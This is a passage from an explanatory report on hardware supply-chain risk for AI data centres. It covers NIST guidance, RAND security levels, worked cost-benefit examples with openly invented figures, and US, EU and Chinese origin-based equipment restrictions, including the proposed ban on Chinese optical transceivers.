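The example closest to the dispute over foreign hardware concerns a company that supplies chips for military and aerospace systems. It is thinking of using a factory in a country with a history of industrial espionage. A committee puts the chance that the country would tamper with the chip undetected, or exploit unknown flaws in it, at 30%. It gives a 40% chance that the country would sell the technology. The committee then compares three options:

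| Option | Increase in cost | Reduction in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tracking of parts | 20% | 10% |
| Stricter rules on provenance and information | 20% | 20% |
| Another supplier | 40% | 80% |

Changing supplier gives the largest reduction in risk for the money, but the committee chooses a mixture of cheaper measures, including labels that are hard to copy. It concludes that these bring the risk back to what it was without the new factory. The example includes no explanation of how such modest measures achieve this. A hard-to-copy label would do little against the factory itself, which could put a genuine label on an altered chip. The committee arrived at the 30% and 40% by judgement, without a calculation.

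In risk treatment, an operator decides whether to accept a risk, avoid it by buying something else, reduce it, or pass part of the cost to a vendor or insurer. Insurance may help least with state-backed attacks, which are governments' main worry. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some losses from such attacks.

Reducing a risk is often cheaper than avoiding it. In another of the guide's examples, an agency worries about counterfeit parts in a telecoms system. Redesigning the system to use a newer part would cost $1 million, while better testing and spare capacity would cost $180,000 and cut the yearly chance of failure from 25% to 8%.

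In the last step, review, the operator checks whether the measures worked and repeats the assessment at set intervals, or sooner if something important changes. For a switch, that could be a new owner, a firmware team that has moved abroad, a new remote-support tool or a newly published flaw. NIST made this a little easier in December 2025 by adding a fillable version of the questionnaire by Boyens and colleagues for deciding what an assessment should cover.

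### NIST's draft on AI data centres

SP 800-161 covers every kind of computing equipment and is not specific to AI data centres. SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, lists tampering with servers, AI chips and networking gear as a threat, but it places the supply chain outside its scope and leaves it to a related initiative. Its chapter on solutions contains no rules for choosing suppliers, inspecting deliveries or writing contracts.

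The closest it comes is advice to adopt "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It also recommends hardware roots of trust and protected areas inside chips. These measures reduce the harm a bad component can do, but they don't help the buyer choose a good one.

Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on 27 July 2026, and the comment period closed on 25 September. Anyone citing it should check whether NIST has since revised or finalised it. The draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein, notes that NIST guidance often ends up in government contracts. Some federal purchases already require SP 800-161, which remains the more useful of the two documents for supply chains.

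### A worked example

Suppose an operator is deciding whether to replace the switches in its AI cluster with ones from a vendor it trusts more. All the figures in this example are invented. Let *p* be the yearly probability that someone compromises the cluster through the switches, *L* the resulting loss, *r* the share of the risk that replacement removes, and *C* the yearly cost of replacement. On average, replacement pays if

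*pLr* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*Lr*)

With a loss of $5 billion, a risk reduction of 80% and a yearly cost of $40 million, the threshold is 40 / (5,000 × 0.8), or 1%.

The operator could instead contain the switches by encrypting traffic and closing their routes to the outside. If this costs $5 million a year and removes 60% of the risk, it is worth the cost when the annual probability of the loss is above 5 / (5,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%. That leaves 40% of the original risk, so replacing the switches as well is worth the cost only when the probability is above 40 / (5,000 × 0.4 × 0.8), or 2.5%.

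The table gives the average yearly cost of each choice, including the expected loss, in millions of dollars.

| Yearly probability of compromise | Do nothing | Contain | Replace | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 7 | 41 | 45 |
| 1.5% | 75 | 35 | 55 | 51 |
| 4% | 200 | 85 | 80 | 61 |

At 1.5%, replacement looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but containment alone costs $20 million less, so an operator that considers only replacement would overspend.

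The 2.5% threshold assumes that replacement removes 80% of the risk left after containment. If both measures mostly block the same attacks, replacement removes less and the threshold rises. If containment stops theft and the remaining risk is sabotage by the vendor, replacement may remove nearly all of it. But the threshold can't fall below 2%, because removing all the remaining risk is worth only 40% of *pL*.

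The value of *r* should be examined as carefully as *p*. Replacement swaps one vendor's risk for another's, so an *r* of 80% means the new switches are a fifth as likely to let an attacker in. If most of the danger comes from unpatched flaws and stolen passwords, the new switches may be nearly as risky as the old ones. If *r* is 20%, replacement without containment is worthwhile only if *p* is above 4%.

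The loss depends on what the operator counts. In its study of protecting model weights, RAND (2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. If a theft cost the operator only $200 million, the replacement threshold would be 25%. A loss of $5 billion makes sense only if the theft also destroys a commercial lead or sabotage stops a very large business.

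A theft could also harm people who have no share in the company, and the company would leave that harm out of its calculation. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. A government might therefore have good reason to pay for a replacement that the operator would reject.

### Why past cases don't give the probability

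An operator can estimate the likelihood of disk failures by counting how many disks failed last year. NIST's slide set *ICT Supply Chain Risk Management* (2013) also uses past frequency for accidents and disasters, but it bases the likelihood of attacks on the attacker's capability and intent. Unlike disk failures, attacks can become more likely when the operator becomes a more valuable target.

Suppose a survey covered 1,000 years of data-centre operation, such as 200 sites for five years each, and found no switch that its vendor had deliberately compromised. A common statistical rule puts the upper limit of the yearly rate of such compromises at 3 divided by the number of years, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This would seem to rule out replacement in the example above.

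But the rule holds only if the survey would have found every compromise. If operators notice only one in ten compromises, the upper limit rises to 3%, which is above even the 2.5% threshold for replacing switches after containment. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because calculating it would require counting the undetected compromises.

Sabotage makes the record even less reliable because it can resemble ordinary failure. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Someone could cause the same symptom on purpose, and the operator might record it as a defective chip.

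Even a perfect record would describe only past conditions. A government might leave its access unused for ten peaceful years and then use it everywhere in the first week of a war. The 1,000 site-years in the survey all come from the same few years of international politics, so they are not 1,000 independent tests.

### Working with an unknown probability

The operator can sometimes decide from a range for *p*, without an exact figure. If its advisers agree that *p* lies between 0.2% and 2%, containment is worth its cost throughout that range, while replacement afterwards never is.

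Because *p* could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, the operator can't be certain about either decision but can compare the costs of being wrong. Unnecessary containment would waste less than $5 million a year, while going without it would cost a net $145 million a year on average if *p* were 5%. Once containment is in place, replacing unnecessarily and wrongly choosing not to replace would each cost about $40 million, so it remains unclear whether replacement is justified.

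Ranges can also give false comfort. Experts who have read the same government warnings may agree with one another and still all be wrong.

#### Planning for a chosen attacker

Worst-case planning avoids the question of how likely an attack is. The operator picks the strongest attacker it wants to withstand and works out what defences that would take. RAND's five security levels are the best-known version for AI:

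| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
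| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

According to Thiergart, a company needs SL5 when it is "the priority target of a nation state cyber effort". A company could need SL5 for its best model's weights and a much lower level for its website.

RAND interviewed 32 experts about how feasible different attacks were for each kind of attacker. The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND averaged their scores, so the ratings are informed judgement. The ratings are estimates of whether an attacker could succeed, which is easier to judge than whether it will try.

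The levels cover theft of weights, not sabotage or loss of service. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted them to research ideas, which someone can steal through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The levels show what it takes to stop a given attacker, but the organisation still has to decide whether to defend against that attacker.

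#### The SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 turns the highest level into detailed requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. They focus on measures that take years to arrange, such as building secure facilities and buying suitable hardware.

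AI chips have some of the longest lead times. A buyer can't add a root of trust or protected memory to a finished chip, so it has to ask for them before the designer sends the chip to the foundry. The draft therefore includes requirements for several stages of procurement:

| Stage | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Review them continuously, screen their developers and use several suppliers where possible |
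| Writing contracts | Specify the chips' security features and make suppliers pass requirements on to subcontractors |
| Accepting deliveries | Test a sample of AI chips, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware |
| Operating the equipment | Inspect critical hardware periodically for tampering |
| Finding no acceptable product | Commission a custom one and keep its source code, build scripts and tests |

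None of the supply-chain controls excludes suppliers by country. Many just require the buyer to follow SP 800-161. The strictest proposed standard for AI security therefore relies on that general guide for most decisions about switches, and its detailed new hardware requirements mainly concern AI chips.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. They suggest using the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government or with its help. A company may therefore be unable to reach SL5 through its own purchasing.

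Worst-case planning suits an asset whose loss would be disastrous, but it sets no limit on spending. Almost any component could be malicious, so an operator with a limited budget still needs to decide where to start.

#### Ranking by access

An operator can also rank components by what they could do if they were malicious. It needs no probability for this, only a good knowledge of its own network. A typical AI cluster might produce this list:

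| Component | Access if malicious | What would move it down the list |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and main processors | Unencrypted weights and prompts | Very little, because they need the data to work |
| BMCs | Control of servers, sometimes including their memory | An isolated management network and verified firmware |
| Back-end switches | Unencrypted traffic, and the ability to stop a training run | Encryption between the chips, and spare paths |
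| Cooling controllers | The ability to stop the cluster | Manual controls and no remote login |
| Standard transceivers | The ability to stop individual links, or many at once if they share firmware | Modules from several makers |

An operator worried mainly about sabotage might rank cooling controllers above BMCs. Whatever the order, the list shows where protection would do most good, and the operator can update it as soon as the network changes.

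This method's weakness is that it does not account for motive. It ranks AI chips highest whoever makes them, although few companies can replace them. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to inspect and contain than what to replace. A sensible order is to rank by access first, then use ranges to test the expensive decisions, and keep worst-case planning for the few assets that justify it.

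### Country of origin as a proxy

A buyer can often find a product's country of origin quickly, which makes it a tempting substitute for *p*. It helps predict which government can put pressure on the vendor, whether that government might become an enemy, and whether a trade dispute could stop spare parts and updates. It is much less useful for predicting coding mistakes, stolen passwords, interception during shipping or a break-in at the vendor.

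A rule based on origin can be informative and still make many mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator has 1,000 types of component, 300 of them from a distrusted country. Three of those 300 contain a backdoor, as do two of the other 700. A component from the distrusted country is then 3.5 times as likely to contain a backdoor.

If the operator removes all 300, it throws out 297 harmless products and leaves two of the five backdoors in place. The replacements carry some risk too, so if they are as safe as the other 700, the expected number of backdoors falls from five to about three. That may be worth paying for in a few critical positions, but it would not justify the expense of replacing every fan and cable.

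Public cases include both missed threats and apparent false alarms. Buyers who trusted Swiss neutrality bought Crypto AG's rigged encryption machines, and customers of Juniper and SolarWinds received altered code from well-regarded American vendors. The Contec patient monitor appeared to contain a Chinese backdoor but was more probably just badly designed. A Chinese buyer who rejected all American equipment would make the same two kinds of mistake.

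The label also doesn't show who writes and signs the firmware. When a component has a lot of access, an assessor should therefore treat its origin as a reason to ask more questions, and give the answers about ownership, updates and remote logins more weight than the label.

#### How AI changes the comparison

Assessors have to divide their attention between deliberate backdoors and ordinary flaws, which AI is making easier to find. The 18-year-old error in servers' start-up code, which AI models at Google and Anthropic found independently in 2026, would have been just as useful to an attacker who found it first. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI lowers the skill attackers need and speeds up their work. They write that the average time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack has "decreased by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they give no unit, so the figure is better evidence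 that the time has fallen than of how much it has fallen.

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious compromise through a switch is 2% from ordinary flaws and 0.2% from a backdoor planted by its vendor. If AI triples the risk from ordinary flaws to 6%, the backdoor's share of the total falls from about 9% to 3%. If a compromise would cost $5 billion, removing 80% of the backdoor risk is worth $8 million a year both before and after that increase. But faster patching becomes about three times as valuable, so it should come first.

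This could reverse if AI helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would have fewer ordinary flaws to exploit and more reason to rely on planted access. AI can help outsiders study firmware, but it can't reveal an extra circuit inside a chip that nobody has taken apart. Origin may therefore come to matter less for firmware that outsiders can study and more for chips.

AI will probably also increase the number of flaws that vendors must report under China's two-day rule. The rule covers American vendors that sell in mainland China as well as Chinese ones. An assessor who records only a vendor's headquarters would miss this exposure, so the questionnaire should also cover where the vendor sells and how quickly it releases fixes.

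## Bans and procurement rules based on origin

Governments sometimes treat a supplier's nationality as decisive, whereas an operator assessing its own switches can weigh it alongside other evidence. The main American tool is the Covered List, in which the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, names communications equipment and services that Congress or national security officials have judged an unacceptable risk. By August 2026 the list included four categories of foreign-made equipment, but neither data-centre switches nor optical transceivers were among them.

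### How the Covered List works

The FCC can list a product only after Congress, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or a group of such agencies determines that the product poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC must then list it.

Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise equipment on the list, and it does not have to find a backdoor or a flaw in the product first. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, as Morrison Foerster explains. The requirement was designed to prevent radio interference, but it applies to far more than radios because almost any digital circuit emits some radio energy.

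A listing normally affects only new models. Companies can keep importing and selling models that are already authorised, and customers can keep using them. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026), a notice issued in June, also stops further imports and sales of older models if the equipment was listed by the end of 2024. This covers models from companies such as Huawei, although customers can keep what they have. Some dealers objected, including one that earned all its revenue from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. The FCC replied that the dealers' losses did not outweigh national security.

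Makers of equipment in the listed foreign-made categories can apply for a conditional approval, which exempts particular products. The Pentagon (which FCC documents call the Department of War) or the Department of Homeland Security decides whether to grant it. Applicants must describe their ownership and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. The first approvals for routers, in April 2026, went to the American companies Netgear, Adtran and Amazon. The process serves industrial policy as well as security, because a plan to move production is little evidence of whether a router's firmware is safe.

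### From named firms to whole categories

The first entries on the FCC's Covered List, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The Russian security company Kaspersky and several Chinese telecoms carriers followed. In December 2025 the FCC began listing equipment by where it was made.

| Date | Foreign-made category | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Exemptions for drones the Pentagon had cleared, drones with enough American content, and toys |
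| 23 March 2026 | Consumer routers | Conditional approvals for some models |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters | Narrower definition from 20 August |
| 28 July 2026 | Advanced mobile robots | A first waiver |

The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) that a category defined by place of production covers much more than any one company's products. The FCC treats a router made in Germany like one made in China, although Morrison Foerster says China is widely understood to be the target.

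Banning a whole category of foreign-made products makes it harder for a manufacturer to evade the ban by using another company's name. In February 2024, researchers disclosed security flaws in doorbell cameras from the Chinese company Eken. Twelve days after an FCC commissioner began investigating, Converge Beauty obtained new FCC identification numbers for electrically identical cameras, using an application signed by Eken employees. A ban on foreign-made doorbell cameras would have covered these products, while a ban on Eken by name could have missed them.

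The router listing covers home routers and small-business models that customers buy from shops and install themselves. The FCC excludes industrial and enterprise equipment, so the listing does not apply to the switches in an AI cluster.

#### Corrections

The FCC has had to correct several listings soon after making them. Within weeks of listing foreign drones, it exempted those that the Pentagon had already cleared for its own use. It narrowed the inverter listing after just over three weeks, which Casper (2026) called a reversal in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*. The FCC (2026) limited the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can accept a remote connection, whether wired or wireless, and exempted those eligible for a tax credit for domestic manufacturing. The entry might therefore affect a data centre's grid-connected batteries.

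The most serious problem was that the rules would have blocked security updates for routers already in American homes. In October 2025 the FCC had barred changes to equipment on the list, including software changes, and in March 2026 it added foreign routers to the list. Volt Typhoon, one of the hacking campaigns cited to justify the listing, had relied on old routers that no longer received security updates.

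The FCC waived the rule for routers on the day it listed them, while drone owners had waited a month for a similar waiver. Both waivers now last until January 2029, and the FCC has proposed making the exemption permanent. FCC chairman Brendan Carr was still defending the expanded list in October, according to *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* (Neenan, 2026).

### The 65% test

To decide whether an inverter is foreign-made, the FCC borrows a test from American procurement law. The inverter counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and

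cost of American components / cost of all components > 65%

The threshold rises to 75% for products delivered from 2029. A product designed in California and assembled in Taiwan is foreign under this test, even if all its parts are American.

Suppose an inverter assembled in Ohio contains $200 worth of parts, of which $140 worth are American. At 70%, it counts as domestic until the end of 2028 and as foreign from 2029, even if nothing about it changes. The other $60 could include the modem and the controller that runs the firmware. The test measures the American share of the parts' value, which suits the aim of bringing factories back, but it is a poor guide to who could gain access to the device.

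The FCC has proposed but not adopted the 65% test for routers. The security determination behind the router listing also counts design and development as stages of production, which comes closer to addressing who wrote the code. But this broader definition could classify many American products as foreign. The FCC has asked whether a device should count as foreign if even one engineer employed abroad worked on its design.

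### Reaching components inside products

A ban on Huawei's own devices does little about a Huawei chip inside another company's product. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted on 22 July, addresses this "component part loophole". The FCC will refuse to authorise a new device containing a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company named on the list if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company.

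The definition covers parts that use digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, which includes nearly every modern chip. The order gives BMCs as an example. The definition excludes cases, cables, simple resistors and other parts that can't run instructions.

Chris McGuire, who filed comments in support, argued that any one company involved in designing or making a chip could compromise the finished device. The technology industry group ITI called categories such as logic-bearing hardware "overbroad and unworkable". The FCC replied that buyers can't inspect the chips in their devices, so manufacturers should bear the cost of checking their suppliers.

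The evidence in the order better supports the claim that components can be dangerous than a rule based on origin. The order cites A2, a Trojan built in a laboratory, and flaws in chips from Samsung and Intel, though neither company is on the list. It also cites AcidRain, malware that wiped modems in Europe in 2022 on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat.

The FCC estimates that its July rules will cost industry up to $300 million once and $40 million a year. It says the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year but does not estimate how many attacks the rules would prevent.

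The component rule applies only to companies named on the list, and it does not cover software or firmware. Zhongji Innolight, a large Chinese transceiver maker, was not on the list published in August. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted the FCC to ban every component from listed companies. Others wanted the rule to cover all suppliers under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The FCC declined for now, citing practical difficulties and a lack of support in the comments it had received.

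#### Who produced a device?

The FCC also proposed several other rules, and the comment period closed in September 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026). One rule would require manufacturers to submit hardware and software bills of materials listing who made each component, where it was made, and what share of the total component value came from each country. The FCC estimates that this would cost up to $10,000 per hardware product and less than $5,000 per existing software program.

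Such lists would still rely on manufacturers telling the truth. The FCC alleges that the drone company Odyssey Robot falsely claimed its drones were made in the United States. The FCC discovered the alleged false claim only because the company had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which said it had not assembled the drones.

Two makers of communication modules disagree about what it means to produce a device. Telit Cinterion wants the definition to include any company that signs the firmware, controls the update servers or holds the keys. Eagle Electronics, an American company, wants to use a foreign design without its product counting as foreign, provided an American company alone controls the firmware and updates and an independent reviewer has checked the product's security. Both proposals depend more on who can change a device after delivery than the 65% test does. If the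 FCC adopted either, its list would match the actual routes of attack more closely, but the FCC would have to verify who held the keys.

### The dispute over Chinese transceivers

In early August 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to ban imports of new Chinese optical transceiver models because of the security fears described earlier. The FCC was working on the ban. Shares in Chinese suppliers fell sharply. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) describes the companies' efforts to calm investors.

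#### Market shares

Chinese companies' share of the market depends on what is counted. Counterpoint Research's widely quoted figure of two-thirds is their share of modules shipped in 2025. Kwon (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, put their share of revenue from data communication modules at about 60%. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, put China's share of the global market at 56%. On any of these measures, other suppliers would have to expand considerably to replace the Chinese ones.

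A report by the Foundation for American Innovation found that two American companies, Coherent and Lumentum, make competing technology but lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors. In response, the House Select Committee on China urged the FCC to keep new China-linked modules out of American networks. The committee said that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, such as Innolight, should not be wiring American data centres.

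Kwon notes that Chinese module makers, in turn, rely on foreign suppliers for some of their most advanced optical parts. A trade war over transceivers could therefore hurt both sides.

#### The industry's response

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that large American cloud companies would bear much of the cost of a ban. On 13 August, ITI wrote to the FCC asking it not to list transceivers. Within weeks of the first Reuters report, Microsoft and a handful of other companies met White House science and national security officials to warn about supplies, according to the Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Microsoft had 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned.

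John Miller, ITI's general counsel, said a ban could arguably halt data-centre construction, because many cloud companies have already bought AI chips that need transceivers.

That warning seems too strong for the plan Reuters described, because companies could still import models that are already authorised. The shortage would develop more slowly, as builders needed newer models or manufacturers had to change a part in an old one. The need to change parts could arise quickly, since less than two months after the router listing, the FCC began granting one-year waivers so that companies could substitute components in existing routers during shortages.

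As of mid-September, new FCC equipment rules did not cover transceivers, and Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that Chinese suppliers had avoided the restrictions. But the FCC was still working on a separate ban in November.

#### The 3.2-terabit threshold

In October the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban only on Chinese modules able to carry 3.2 terabits per second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed in November that this threshold was under consideration. Production of such modules is not expected to increase substantially until 2028, and widespread installation is expected in 2029.

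The fastest ports on the Edgecore switch described earlier run at 1.6 terabits per second, so this threshold would not affect today's AI clusters. It would give American manufacturers time to expand and might avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

The threshold makes little sense as protection against spying, however. Faster modules aren't inherently better at reading traffic, and the most plausible spying module would work on a slower link. Chinese modules already on sale could also remain in use for years. The threshold is much easier to justify as a way to keep the United States from depending on China for the next generation of modules.

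In September a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to bar the federal government from using Chinese-made transceivers in sensitive government systems. The bill would protect the systems where a compromise could do the most harm, while leaving most private data centres free to use the transceivers.

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies. The FCC had not commented publicly on transceivers by 11 November, and no ban was publicly known by early December.

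### Other American powers

The United States has three other tools that people often confuse with the Covered List.

| Tool | What it restricts | Effect on a private AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List | New FCC authorisations | It can't buy new models of listed equipment |
| Section 889 | Federal purchases and contractors | It may have to remove listed equipment to win federal contracts |
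| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Defence purchases from listed companies | It can still buy from them for commercial use |
| Commerce Department's supply-chain powers | Transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries | Commerce could ban a purchase or impose conditions |

Section 889 of the annual defence law Congress passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from the same five Chinese companies that later became the first entries on the Covered List. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as an important part of their systems. A cloud company with one Huawei switch in an office unrelated to its federal work may have to remove the switch or obtain a waiver to keep its federal business.

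The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it believes have ties to China's military. Since 30 June 2026 it has been barred from signing new contracts with them, and restrictions on buying their products through other companies follow a year later. The list does not prohibit Microsoft from buying Innolight's transceivers, and being on it is not evidence that a company's products contain backdoors.

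The Commerce Department has the broadest of these powers. Under a 2019 executive order, it can block transactions involving technology from countries it designates as foreign adversaries. It used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky's security software in 2024, and the FCC then added the software to the Covered List. Commerce could also let an operator keep using equipment under certain conditions, such as a ban on remote access from China.

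In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several of the Commerce Department's planned restrictions before a meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. They included limits on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres and a ban on routers from TP-Link, a company founded in China. The next month, the FCC listed foreign-made consumer routers of every brand. This sequence shows that the timing of restrictions depends on diplomacy as well as technical evidence. The delay doesn't mean that officials considered Chinese data-centre equipment safe, and an operator can't assume equipment is safe because it hasn't been banned.

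### Europe's proposals

The European Union has so far left most of these decisions to its member states. In January 2020 they agreed a set of voluntary measures for 5G networks, which included restricting high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network. Countries applied the measures very differently.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making such restrictions binding. Under its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the EU could designate countries that pose serious cybersecurity concerns and identify high-risk suppliers under their control. It could then restrict those suppliers' products in the most important parts of systems across 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure such as data centres. Mobile operators would have up to three years to remove these products from key parts of their networks.

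The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Huawei objected that it would exclude suppliers by country of origin instead of by evidence and technical standards. The objection is partly fair, because the proposal would let officials act because a government has power over a supplier, without finding a flaw. But they would have to assess the risk and which parts of a system matter most, whereas the American router listing treats every foreign country alike.

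Germany shows how a government can restrict a supplier according to what its equipment does. In 2024 its mobile operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In the radio and transport networks, they have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese companies' critical management systems but can keep other equipment, such as antennas. The agreement targets the software that could alter or shut down many devices at once, but the operators still depend on those companies for firmware and spare parts.

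### China's restrictions

China also excludes foreign technology without publishing proof of a backdoor. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, saying the chips had "relatively serious" security problems that it did not describe.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed chips or cancel planned purchases. Projects further along were to be decided case by case, which limited the cost. The order went further than the American router listing, which allows people to keep equipment they already own.

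In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Officials reportedly feared that the software could send confidential information abroad. The concern is plausible because security software often has high privileges and a connection to its vendor, but Beijing published no evidence that these products had been used for spying.

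China's government procurement rules resemble the American domestic-content test. Since January 2026, bids offering goods that qualify as Chinese-made have received a 20% price advantage over competing foreign goods. The rules also provide for a minimum share of domestic components for each product. As in the United States, the same policy can support both security and domestic manufacturers, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each aim contributed.

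### The arguments for and against a ban

The main argument for a ban is that it doesn't require proof of a backdoor. A government that waited for proof might get it only after an attack, and even years of inspection may not establish whether a backdoor exists, as with Britain's reviews of Huawei. If a government has good reason to distrust a supplier and safe alternatives cost only slightly more, a ban may be cheaper than inspecting every product.

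Critics answer that without a standard of proof, a government can exclude almost anything. China's complaint about American bans and NVIDIA's complaint about Chinese suspicion both have some merit. A government can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, limiting the ban to equipment with dangerous access, and reviewing the ban regularly. Conditional approvals let suppliers answer the suspicion, but only if the conditions concern security and not just factory locations.

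Supporters also argue that a ban removes China's leverage before a crisis. If American companies bought most of their next-generation transceivers from China, Beijing could threaten to withhold modules or spare parts even if none contained a backdoor. Restrictions announced well before a new generation reaches the market would encourage other suppliers to build factories. China can make the same argument about American AI chips with more evidence, because Washington has already restricted their supply.

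But removing leverage takes years, and a ban can provoke retaliation in the meantime. In October 2025, during a wider trade dispute, China announced tighter export controls on rare-earth materials, which many electronic products need. It suspended them the following month, after reaching a truce with the United States. If China responded to a transceiver ban by restricting parts that have no other large supplier, American data-centre builders could lose access to parts that the ban did not cover.

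Bans also usually leave installed equipment in place, and removing it is expensive. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to help small American carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC later estimated that the work would cost nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. A ban on new models avoids much of this cost but leaves most of today's risk in place until the equipment wears out.

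Delays caused by a ban can cost more than the banned component. Suppose an AI cluster's chips cost $3 billion and become obsolete after five years. Each idle month wastes about $50 million, so a three-month wait for permitted transceivers would cost $150 million. If a compromise would cost $5 billion and the ban removed 80% of the risk for those five years, the ban would be worth the delay only if the yearly probability of compromise exceeded $150 million / (5 × $5 billion × 0.8), or 0.75%. Higher prices for permitted parts would raise this threshold, while counting harm to people outside the company would lower it.

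Equipment that replaces a banned product may have vulnerabilities of its own, and a manufacturer rushing to meet sudden demand has less time to find them. A government could instead require prompt patches, a guaranteed period of support, verifiable firmware and control over remote logins, whatever the supplier's nationality. The case for banning a particular supplier is strongest when that supplier would be willing to sign a malicious update, because these requirements would not protect an operator from one.
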